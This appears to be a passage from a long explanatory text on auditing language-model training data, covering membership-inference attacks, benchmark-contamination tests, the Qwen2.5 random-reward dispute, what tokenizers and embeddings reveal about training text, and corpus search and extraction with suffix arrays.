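The scores so far take little compute, and an attack that uses more might do better. In the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, the attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a collection of texts. About half of the models are therefore trained on any given text, and the attacker compares the target model's loss on that text with the losses of the models trained on it and those that weren't, to see which set it fits better. This is the same idea as the measurement of counterfactual memorisation, but here the many small models are used to judge one particular model.

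In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models per attack. When the models made a single pass through the amount of data considered optimal for their size, 20 tokens per weight, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model of 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Training on less data, or repeating it, could raise the AUC more. For a model of 140 million weights, it rose from 0.683 to 0.753 with about a seventh of the data. In a separate run on the full amount, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

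These figures probably overstate how well the attacks work on current models. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 170 tokens per weight, and Duan and colleagues found that attacks generally got weaker as training went on. An outsider also can't train 128 models on random halves of a corpus that the developer hasn't published.

Correctly detecting that a text was in the training data also tells us little about whether the model can reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues judged most likely to have been in the training data, 713 were. They then estimated how many attempts the model would need to produce the next 50 tokens of such a text when given the first 50. Even the easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

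Attacks are also less reliable when few of the candidate texts were in the training data. If 100 out of 10,000 were, an attack that catches 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate will flag 10 members and 99 non-members, so about nine out of ten flags will be wrong. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the share of correct flags fell from nearly all to substantially less under realistic conditions, including rare members. It recommends using the scores to rank texts, which still works reasonably well.

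Combining many texts strengthens the evidence. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) pooled the scores of paragraphs into a single score for a document or a collection of documents, and reported the first successful membership inference on pre-trained language models. Pooling may also help detect whether a benchmark was in the training data, since a benchmark is a collection of texts. But pooling amplifies differences in date or topic just as well as traces of training, so the non-members have to match the members even more closely.

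### The ordering test

The ideal match for a benchmark would be the same questions in a different order. This is the idea behind a test by Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. Benchmarks usually come as a file with the questions in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The tester joins the questions together in the published order and records the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text. The tester then does the same for m random orders. If r of them get a higher log-probability than the published order, then

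$$p = \frac{r + 1}{m + 1}$$

With 99 random orders, all less probable than the published one, p is 0.01.

This limits false alarms. If the model never saw the file and the order of the questions is arbitrary, the published order is just another random order. Among 100 orders, it is equally likely to take any rank, so it ranks first by luck 1% of the time. The dates, topics and difficulty of the questions can't cause a false alarm, because every order contains the same questions. A tester who flags a model only when p is at most 0.01 will wrongly flag at most 1% of clean models. None of the scores described earlier has this guarantee.

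Getting a p-value of one in a billion this way would take about a billion shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also use a faster version. They divide the benchmark into 50 or so blocks and, within each block, compare the probability the model assigns to the published order with the average for some shuffled orders. They then use a t-test to check whether the published order is more probable overall. The guarantee for this version is only approximate.

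They tried the faster version on a 1.4-billion-weight model that they had trained on data containing ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in a billion, but missed all three that appeared only once (p = 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48). In further trials, detection became reliable at around four copies. They found little sign of leaks when they tested four public models on eight benchmarks. The smallest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions, which is borderline given how many combinations they tried.

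A clean result doesn't rule out a leak. Mistral 7B also passed on GSM8K (p = 0.51), although the Mistral family did noticeably worse on the matched new problems of GSM1k. Both findings can hold if the training data contained some of the questions, or reworded copies, rather than the whole file in order. Oren and colleagues say the test can't exclude such a partial leak.

The guarantee also depends on the order being arbitrary, and often nobody knows whether it is. If a file groups its questions by topic, a model that never saw the file may still assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, because each question makes the next easier to predict. MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, comes in 57 files, and the test flagged 14 of them even for models that couldn't have seen them. Oren and colleagues left those files out and ask benchmark makers to shuffle their questions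 before publishing.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and found contamination in every model it tested except the base version of Google's Gemma. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, groups several questions under each paragraph, so its order is unlikely to be arbitrary unless someone shuffled it first, and this could trigger the test without contamination. But the grouping should have affected the Gemma base model too. The test did flag the fine-tuned Gemma, so the questions may have leaked in during fine-tuning, though the test can't confirm that.

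### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

A dispute about Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how much one can learn with the weights but without the training data. Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally rewards right answers, but in 2025 Shao, Li and colleagues reported an experiment that gave out rewards at random. According to a later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

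Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had what it needed, which could have been memory of the test questions or something more general.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued for memorization. They gave models the first part of each problem and checked whether the models wrote the rest word for word. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with the original question, whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question. The table shows how often models completed a problem word for word from its first 60%.

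| Benchmark (number of problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B (fine-tuned) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 54.6% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83) | 42.2% | 48.2% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Llama column suggests how often a model can complete these problems by guessing. The two AIME rows make a good comparison because they come from the same contest a year apart, and Qwen completed problems only from the older year. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only the first 60% of each problem, compared with 2.4% for Llama. These results would be hard to explain unless Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 problems or close copies.

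The fine-tuned Qwen3 model was much worse at completing test questions than its base model, although both had the same pre-training, presumably because it had learned to answer questions instead of continuing them. A chat model that fails to complete a test question may therefore still have been trained on it, and someone without access to the base model may not detect this.

Qwen had seen the test, but that alone doesn't explain why random rewards helped. Part of the gain seems to come from formatting. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's question, and 72.2% without it. That 21.6-point difference is about as large as the gain Shao and colleagues reported, though the set-ups may not have been identical. Wu and colleagues accept that much of the improvement was adaptation to the template,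 but read it as a sign of recall. It needn't be, because learning to cope with a template would help on new questions too.

To test the effect of the leak, Wu and colleagues randomly generated arithmetic problems, such as long sums of fractions and powers. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the original model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most marginal gains on five-step problems, which gradually disappeared on ten-step problems. They concluded that the leak was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

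The arithmetic problems are new, but they require long, careful calculation and no ideas, while competition problems require an idea and a little calculation. The correct reward was also different, since it gave partial credit for close answers. A fairer test would use new competition problems of the same difficulty. AIME 2025 comes closest, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished there. This is consistent with a leak, although a modest gain would be easy to miss with only 30 hard problems.

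### Habit or memory?

Shao and colleagues instead proposed that random rewards bring out Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in computer code. Their proposed mechanism depends on clipping, a part of the training algorithm that keeps training stable. Clipping stops the algorithm from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved about 20% from its old value. For a token with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore never stops upward pushes on such a token but sometimes stops downward ones, so random pushes tend to make likely tokens even likelier.

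Wu and colleagues propose the same mechanism, but think the likely tokens were memorised answers to MATH-500. They point out that Qwen gave the numbers in its MATH-500 answers consistently high probabilities even before the training, and that its responses changed less there than on the new arithmetic. But easy problems also produce high probabilities and consistent responses. The two explanations may even overlap. Some of Qwen's answers to half-finished problems contained Python code that was never run, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data included test problems with worked solutions. If so, the model could have learned the code and the answers from the same pages.

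Other researchers favor a third explanation, model strength, which *Checking the Checkers* describes. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter much, and they find gains in models other than Qwen. A strong model makes few mistakes, so random rewards reinforce few of them. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the researchers trained on a set of problems drawn largely from competitions, including AMC and AIME, and considered it clean because Qwen2.5-Math's developers don't list those sources. That argument is weak because, as the table shows, the model could complete 42% of one set of AMC problems and 20% of the AIME problems from 2024. Whether or not the exact problems overlap, a list of sources can't replace a search of the corpus.

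The best evidence that random rewards can work without a leak comes from OLMo 2, whose checkpoints are public. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight model with correct and random rewards and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. Neither kind of reward helped checkpoints from early in pre-training much. For later pre-training checkpoints, correct rewards helped, but random ones still had little effect. For checkpoints from the next training stage, which used more task-focused data, random rewards could also produce large gains.

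One experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Under random rewards, accuracy on the real test problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When the instruction was removed too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training prompts contained no questions, so the model can't have been recalling answers to them. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

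The best runs make the effect look more dependable than it is. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% and reached 80% in its best run, but its average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The earlier checkpoint never got above 9.5%. This seems to rule out the rewarded responses as the sole explanation for the gains, but it does less to explain why Qwen gained so much on MATH-500.

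So a gain from random rewards isn't good evidence of a leak. The lack of a gain isn't good evidence of clean data either, because the model may not be at a stage where random rewards help. Completing a test question word for word is still much stronger evidence that the model has seen it.

With access to Qwen's corpus, researchers could have checked which of the 500 problems it contained, how many times, and whether the solutions were there too. They could then have compared the effect of random rewards on those problems and on the rest. The gain should be concentrated in the leaked problems if it came from remembered answers, but should extend to the others if it came from reasoning in code or getting used to the template. With only the weights, researchers can approximate this comparison by sorting the problems by whether Qwen can complete them, but some that it can't complete may still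 have been in the data. The corpus would not have shown why random rewards help. OLMo 2's corpus is public, and finding that out still took experiments on its checkpoints.

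## What does a tokenizer reveal?

Companies that keep a model's weights private often publish its tokenizer, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate what a query will cost. Developers often build the tokenizer from a sample of the model's training text, so it gives outsiders some idea of what that otherwise secret text contains. It also explains some wrong answers that look like bad reasoning, though it contains nothing about how the model reaches an answer.

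### How byte-pair encoding works

Almost all current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually three. The training program splits its text into words, counts every pair of neighbouring tokens within a word, and joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants, which is about 200,000 tokens for OpenAI's recent models. If the first merge joins "t" and "h", a later one may join "th" and "e" into "the".

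To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so the published file normally contains the ordered list. Each merge joined the pair that was most common in the training text after all the earlier merges. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Mixture Inference* that the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joined a semicolon and the line break after it. This pair almost never appears in prose, but it ends most lines in languages such as C and Java, so the tokenizer's training text must have included a lot of code.

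### From merges to proportions

Hayase and colleagues worked out how to calculate the amount of code, or of French or Hindi, from the merge list. They collect a sample of each category of text and look for the proportions that would have produced the merges in their published order. Let α<sub>i</sub> be the share of category i, and let c be the number of times a pair occurs in a fixed amount of text from that category after the first t − 1 merges. If m is the pair merged at step t, then

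$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p} \quad \text{for every other pair } p$$

The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Take a mix of only English and code, with invented counts. Suppose "th" occurs 30 times per 1,000 bytes of English and 5 times per 1,000 bytes of code, while a semicolon plus line break occurs 2 and 40 times. If English makes up a share e of the mix and "th" was the first merge, then

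$$30e + 5(1-e) \;\ge\; 2e + 40(1-e)$$

which gives 63e ≥ 35, so English is at least 5/9 of the mix, or about 56%. Now suppose the second merge was the semicolon plus line break, and that it beat "in", which occurs 20 times per 1,000 bytes of English and 10 times per 1,000 bytes of code. Then 2e + 40(1 − e) ≥ 20e + 10(1 − e), so English is at most 62.5%. Two merges have already narrowed the range to about seven percentage points. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each one beat every other pair available at the time.

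The researchers' samples aren't the original text, so with real data some of the inequalities contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations but charge for them:

$$v^{(t)} + v_p + \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p}$$

They choose the shares that make the sum of all the v's as small as possible. There is one v for each merge and one for each rival pair, so a pair that happens to be too common in the samples adds to the sum only once, not at every step. Minimising a sum under inequalities like these is a standard problem called a linear program. This one can have tens of billions of inequalities, so the solver starts with a few and keeps adding those that its current answer violates until it violates none. Solving it took up to a day for commercial tokenizers.

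To test the method, the team trained 100 tokenizers for each setting on mixtures with known proportions. The table shows the typical error in a category's share, in percentage points, converted from the paper's squared errors. The simpler method in the third column assigns each vocabulary token to the category where it is most common, then counts the tokens in each category.

| Mixture | Linear program | Counting tokens | Guessing |
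|---|---|---|---|
| 10 natural languages | 0.015 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 programming languages | 0.07 | 6 | 12 |
| Web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code | 1.3 | 15 | 20 |

Languages are easy to tell apart because they have different words. Books and web pages mostly use the same words in slightly different proportions, so the error for them is about 90 times as large. The error in the first row also depends on the samples coming from the same source as the tokenizer's training text. When Hayase and colleagues estimated the ten-language mixtures with samples from Wikipedia instead of the web, the typical error rose to 1.7 points. The error for a commercial tokenizer is probably closer to that, since outsiders don't know exactly which web pages, books or code it was trained on.

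### Whose text is it?

The estimates for published tokenizers can be set beside what the developers had disclosed.

| Tokenizer | Estimated training text | What the developer had disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English, including 15% books | Web pages linked from Reddit, filtered for English |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code, 3% non-English text | The first model in the family trained on text and code |
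| GPT-4o | 39% non-English text, with 68 languages at 0.1% or more | Better performance in languages other than English |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 39% English | Very little |
| Llama | 23% books | 4.5% books in the model's training data |
| Llama 3 (new merges only) | 48% non-English text, 30% code | More than 5% non-English text in the model's training data |

The increases in code from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 and in non-English text with GPT-4o are large compared with any plausible error, and they match what OpenAI had said about the models. The estimates for books are less certain. The study estimated that books made up between 7% and 26% of the training text for every tokenizer, even GPT-2's, which was supposed to be trained on web pages. Some books may have got into that text, as OpenAI found to some extent, but the method could also have counted well-edited web pages as books.

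The two Llama rows show that a tokenizer and its model can be trained on different mixes of text. A developer who wants a model to handle Hindi efficiently needs Hindi tokens, so they may put far more Hindi in the tokenizer's training mix than in the model's. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta did something similar with books for the first Llama. For Llama 3, Meta copied the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own, mainly to cover more languages. The 48% in the table applies only to the text used to learn the added merges.

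Developers often copy tokenizers from other models, which can make a tokenizer useless for estimating the training mix of the model that uses it. Olmo 3's tokenizer derives from cl100k, which OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An estimate from this tokenizer would put code at about 63% of Olmo 3's training mix, but the mix Ai2 published is about 7% code. Researchers need to check that a developer didn't take its tokenizer from somebody else before using it to study a model's data.

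### Did the text include a particular website?

Knowing that 39% of the text was in other languages doesn't show whether the text included a particular page. Finding that out requires membership inference, which researchers have recently tried on tokenizers instead of models. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a tokenizer on a random half of 4,133 websites from C4, a public collection of web pages, and then tried to work out which sites were in that half.

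Their approach resembles the likelihood-ratio attack on models but needs far less computation. They trained 96 "shadow" tokenizers on other random selections of sites, each in about a minute and a half. One method tested whether the target's merge order was closer to that of shadow tokenizers trained with a given site or without it. It did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.495 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Another method ignored merge order and used only unusual tokens, which had entered the vocabulary in one group of shadow tokenizers but never in the other. This raised the AUC to 0.771 and identified 34.6% of the member sites at a 1% false-positive rate. For the largest sites, with 800 to 1,200 pages, the AUC was 0.882.

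These figures are higher than the best ones for models trained on a single pass through their data, though a whole website is easier to detect than a single document. Much of the earlier work was undermined because members and non-members differed in date or topic. Tong and colleagues avoided this mistake. A classifier that saw only their texts and no tokenizer scored 0.513, so the two groups didn't differ noticeably in either respect.

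Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why the vocabulary is informative and the merge order isn't. They treat a string as entering the vocabulary if it occurs often enough in the training text:

$$f_{\text{rest}}(t) + f_{\text{site}}(t) \;\ge\; \theta$$

Here θ is the threshold, f<sub>rest</sub> is the number of times string t occurs in the rest of the text, and f<sub>site</sub> is the number of times it occurs on the site, which counts only if the site was included. Suppose the threshold is 1,000. The word "because" will exceed it with or without the site, so finding that word in the vocabulary isn't evidence that the site was included. A username that occurs 970 times elsewhere and 50 times on the site exceeds the threshold only if the site was included. The best evidence therefore comes from tokens that are rare in general but frequent on the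 site. Real BPE is more complicated because the vocabulary size is limited and each merge changes the counts for later ones.

Jain and colleagues therefore measured how much of a site's text the target tokenizer covers with rare tokens, and compared this with the amount expected from shadow tokenizers trained without the site. On the same benchmark, the AUC rose from 0.771 to 0.875 for the largest vocabulary, with at most 20 shadow tokenizers instead of 96. With a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens, however, the new method identified 23.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 26.8% for the old one, perhaps because a small vocabulary has less room for rare strings.

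This is consistent with the work on proportions, because changing the share of code from 10% to 60% reorders thousands of merges, while adding one website to thousands of others hardly moves any. Randomising the merge order would interfere with estimates of the mix, but when Jain and colleagues tried it as a defence, an attacker who knew about it still reached an AUC of 0.71. Removing tokens that identified member sites also left traces, because the tokenizer then split those sites' text into more pieces.

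A developer could also leave out the merge list. In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) found that Qwen2-7B performed almost the same when its tokenizer took the longest matching token from left to right, which requires only the vocabulary. But Hayase and colleagues note that anyone can rebuild the merge list if the vocabulary is still in the order the tokens were created in, so the developer would also have to shuffle the vocabulary. The rare tokens would remain visible even after shuffling.

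Nobody has shown that membership inference works on a commercial tokenizer, because the list of sites it learned from is secret. It would probably be harder than in these experiments, where the tokenizer learned from only about 2,000 sites. A commercial tokenizer presumably learns from many more, so few sites would push a string over the threshold by themselves. A site or document that repeats a string found nowhere else is an exception. When Tong and colleagues inserted a made-up string 40 times into one document, they could detect that document every time.

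### What the weights add

OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", which comes from the Reddit username davidjl123. This token shows that the tokenizers' training text included Reddit comments or something copied from them. One needs the weights, or at least some answers from the model, to find out whether the model itself trained on the string.

A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and looks it up whenever the token occurs. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them when the token appears in the training text. If a string appeared thousands of times in the text used to build the tokenizer but never in the text used to train the model, the string has its own token, but the token's embedding stays more or less random. A prompt containing such a token, which researchers call a glitch token, gives the model an input it never learned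 to interpret.

*SolidGoldMagikarp II* describes how, in January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins were looking at the embeddings of GPT-2 and a related model when they found odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", among the tokens closest to the centre of all 50,257 embeddings. When people asked ChatGPT to repeat one of these strings, it would often say a different word, evade the question or break off. Readers commenting on the original post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had each posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. Their usernames were probably common in the text used to build the tokenizer, and then mostly filtered out of the text OpenAI used to train the model.

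A token can also be under-trained even though its string is common. BPE builds long tokens from shorter ones, so GPT-2's vocabulary contains " practition", which was used to build " practitioner". The tokenizer then uses the longer token nearly everywhere the string " practition" occurs. In a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, " practition" appeared by itself only 13 times, mostly in misspellings and broken lines. An under-trained token therefore doesn't prove that the model's training data lacked the string.

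*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) made the search for rare tokens systematic by combining an analysis of the tokenizer with signs in the weights and test prompts. It also checked the signs against an OLMo model, whose training data is public, so anyone can count how often each token occurred. The check requires a public corpus, but someone with only the weights of another model can then use the same signs to look for its rare tokens.

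### The gpt-oss embeddings

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered for harmful content. The models' tokenizer extends GPT-4o's, and GPT-5 uses the same tokens for ordinary text. Outsiders could therefore look for odd tokens in the open weights and try them on GPT-5, whose weights are closed.

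A study published that September did this by measuring the norm of each token's embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step of training, so an embedding that never gets an update should end up very small. This reasoning works best if the model has separate tables for reading and for producing tokens, because otherwise a token's embedding changes even when the token never occurs. gpt-oss does have separate tables, since its model card lists 1.16 billion weights for them, which matches two tables of 201,088 tokens with 2,880 numbers each. OpenAI doesn't say whether it applied weight decay to them.

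About 936 tokens had norms of around 2, while the largest norms were above 200. Nearly all of the 936 were placeholders that OpenAI had reserved for special purposes, and the rest were mainly single bytes, most of which can't occur in valid text. This suggests the method finds unused tokens, but it reveals almost nothing about which web pages were in the training data.

The more interesting strings had unusually high norms, which the study couldn't explain. Many were Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Chinese is written without spaces, so BPE can turn a whole advertising slogan into one token if it occurs often enough. The study asked five models, including GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models, to translate these tokens and name their language, four times each. GPT-5 recognised 18 of the 49 listed tokens every time and never recognised 19. Claude, which has a different tokenizer,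 always answered correctly, so the phrases weren't hard to understand.

A correct translation is fairly strong evidence that GPT-5 trained on that token, because the model receives only the token's number and can't work out the meaning from the characters, as a person could. But the model may have seen a phrase from an adult website somewhere else. Some pages on GitHub, where programmers share code, list such phrases so that moderation software can block them.

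The study tested this possibility by comparing the number of GitHub search results for each phrase with the number of correct answers. The rank correlation was 0.448. With 49 tokens, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.65, so there is probably some relationship. This slightly overstates the evidence, because many of the phrases are variants of each other and so aren't independent. The measurements are also noisy. One phrase appears twice in the results, perhaps as two tokens that differ by a space, and GPT-5 recognised one of them in two or three of its four attempts and the other in none.

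A larger sample would measure the correlation more precisely but wouldn't show that OpenAI used GitHub. Phrases that are common on GitHub are likely to be common elsewhere on the web too, as the study acknowledges. The evidence would be stronger if GitHub counts still predicted recognition among phrases that were equally common on the rest of the web. The test supports the claim that some of these phrases were in the training data, but it provides very little evidence about where they came from.

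### Mistakes that look like bad reasoning

When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word in Malayalam, a language of southern India, that apparently means "people". Copying a word takes no reasoning, and the model seems to have known roughly what this one meant. But it lacked the spelling because the whole word is one rare token.

Common words can cause a milder form of the same trouble. If "strawberry" is a single token, nothing in the prompt shows how many times it contains the letter r. The model has to learn the spelling from other text, such as dictionaries or passages that spell the word out. It may guess the spelling of rarer tokens. GPT-4o spelled "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", as "Chanceability". When asked for every second letter of "SUPERHOST", GPT-4o-mini first misspelled it as "SPARENT". Someone who saw only the final letters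 might think the model couldn't count by twos.

Tokenization causes a similar problem with numbers. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a token for every number from 0 to 999 and none for longer ones, and it groups digits from the left, so it splits 1234 into 123 and 4 but leaves 567 whole. To add the two, the model has to line up the 4, which is its own token, with the 7, which is part of a longer one. Users have reported that GPT-4o does better when the number of digits is divisible by three, which would fit, because the groups then match thousands and millions. Writing 1,234 with a comma also puts the break in the right place. If a model can add numbers with commas but not without them, its errors come from how the digits are grouped rather than from an inability to add.

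Sawada and Goyal measured how much the way text is split into tokens can affect a model's performance. They gave Qwen2-7B the same questions in the usual tokens and then split into single characters, without changing the weights. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 62.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and from 86.9% to 86.0% on a set of school science questions. The model could evidently read words letter by letter, although it had rarely seen them split that way, so it must have learned a good deal about spelling. The drop was larger for longer outputs. A score for how closely its continuations of scientific papers resembled human writing fell from 0.904 to 0.399.

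A three-point loss on MMLU is small, but it is about the same size as o1-preview's drop on GSM-Symbolic. New names and numbers produce new tokens, so a model may do worse on them even if it never saw the original questions. This is one reason to repeat such tests with a calculator or a short program, as Długosz and colleagues did.

Tokenization is much less of an obstacle for recent models, which can write out their work before answering. gpt-oss-120b still uses GPT-4o's three-digit tokens, yet at high reasoning effort it solved 92.5% of the 2025 AIME problems without tools and 97.9% with them. The smaller gpt-oss model writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average. In that much space, a model can write out each letter or digit separately and work through them in order, or, if it has the tools, count them with a line of Python. Errors are more likely when it has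 to answer immediately, or when the word is a rare token whose spelling it never learned. Asking for the spelling first will often show the cause of an error. If the model spells the word correctly but still miscounts the letters, the tokenizer is probably not the cause.

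## How is memorised text found when the corpus can be searched?

If a developer publishes the training corpus, researchers can search it for a passage instead of inferring from a model's probabilities whether the passage was in it. Olmo 3's corpus has about 6 trillion tokens, so scanning all of them for every phrase would take far too long. Researchers therefore build an index once, which takes considerable computing resources, and can then search it in a fraction of a second.

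### A sorted list of every position

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that relies on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. In the nine-word corpus "the dog saw the cat and the dog ran", for example, the two positions where "the dog" starts are next to each other in the list.

| Row | Starts at word | Text from there |
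|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the dog ran |
| 2 | 5 | cat and the dog ran |
| 3 | 8 | dog ran |
| 4 | 2 | dog saw the cat and … |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the cat and the … |
| 7 | 4 | the cat and the dog ran |
| 8 | 7 | the dog ran |
| 9 | 1 | the dog saw the cat … |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. To find "the dog", the program first looks at the middle row, "ran". "The dog" comes later in the alphabet, so the program ignores the first five rows and looks at the middle of the rest. It soon arrives at rows 8 and 9, which give the number of occurrences (two) and their positions (words 7 and 1). Each look halves the remaining rows, so a list of 6 trillion positions takes about 43 looks.

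The list also helps when a phrase isn't in the corpus. "The dog barked" would belong between rows 7 and 8. Because the list is alphabetical, one of those two rows must share the longest beginning with the phrase. Row 7 shares only "the" and row 8 shares "the dog", so "the dog" is the longest beginning of the phrase that occurs in the corpus.

A real index sorts tokens instead of words and takes up about 7 bytes per token. The Infini-gram search engine indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days and can count a phrase's occurrences in under 20 milliseconds. The index of Olmo 3's pre-training data takes up 52 terabytes. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) puts the time needed to build it at 60,000 to 70,000 CPU hours, or about three weeks on a machine with 128 processors. That is much less computing than training the model requires,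 but more than most people who download the corpus have available. The finished index has many uses, such as testing whether a model is more accurate about things its corpus mentions often.

### Tracing an answer

Ai2's OlmoTrace uses infini-gram to search for pieces of a model's answer. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, describes the procedure:

1. Find the stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't start or end in the middle of a word or run on past the end of a sentence.
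2. Drop every stretch that lies inside a longer one. If the toy corpus were the training data and the answer were "the cat and the dog barked", only "the cat and the dog" would remain.
3. Multiply together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keep the stretches with the lowest products. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so 10 for an answer of 200 tokens. This favours long stretches and unusual words over phrases like "on the other hand".
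4. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, picked at random if there are more, and rank them by how well their words match the question and answer.

For the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, the search covers 3.2 billion documents, including the fine-tuning data. A smaller OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as the date its knowledge ended, although its pre-training data ended in December 2022. OlmoTrace found fine-tuning examples that contained the wrong date, and Ai2 removed statements of this kind from the data for the 32-billion-weight model. These examples are a convincing explanation for the error because the date was specific and wrong, and the model could hardly have inferred it.

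Matches are harder to interpret when the answer is correct. On a problem from the 2024 AIME, a model gave the value of a binomial coefficient, and OlmoTrace found the whole expression several times in the training data. Liu remarks that the model could easily have memorised it. The model could also have calculated the value, and the search does not show which it did.

### Extraction

Researchers can also start from the training text and test whether the model reproduces it, as Merullo and colleagues did with OLMo 2. The standard extraction test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage, generates the next 50 by taking the most probable token each time, and checks whether they match the original. The test needs only a passage known to be in the training data, not the whole corpus, so it also works on open-weight models if outsiders know one of the collections used to train them.

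The standard test can miss a memorised passage because of a single punctuation mark. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B, always taking the most probable next token, continued a sentence about Tom and Daisy almost perfectly but failed the test because it ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. When the model samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it writes the exact text 14.3% of the time.

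Probabilistic extraction measures this chance directly. If z is the 100-token passage, then

$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

A model that gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90% has only a 0.5% chance of writing them all, because 0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.005. The tester can get all 50 probabilities by running the model once over the passage, without generating any text.

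Near-verbatim extraction also counts copies with small differences. In the *Gatsby* example, the version with the ellipsis has a probability of 14.8%, and another with two small changes has 6.7%. Together with the exact text, they total about 36%, two and a half times the probability of the exact text alone. Many more such versions exist, and a single run gives the probability of only one, so Cooper and colleagues developed a search that collects the most likely versions and adds up their probabilities.

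### Two hundred books

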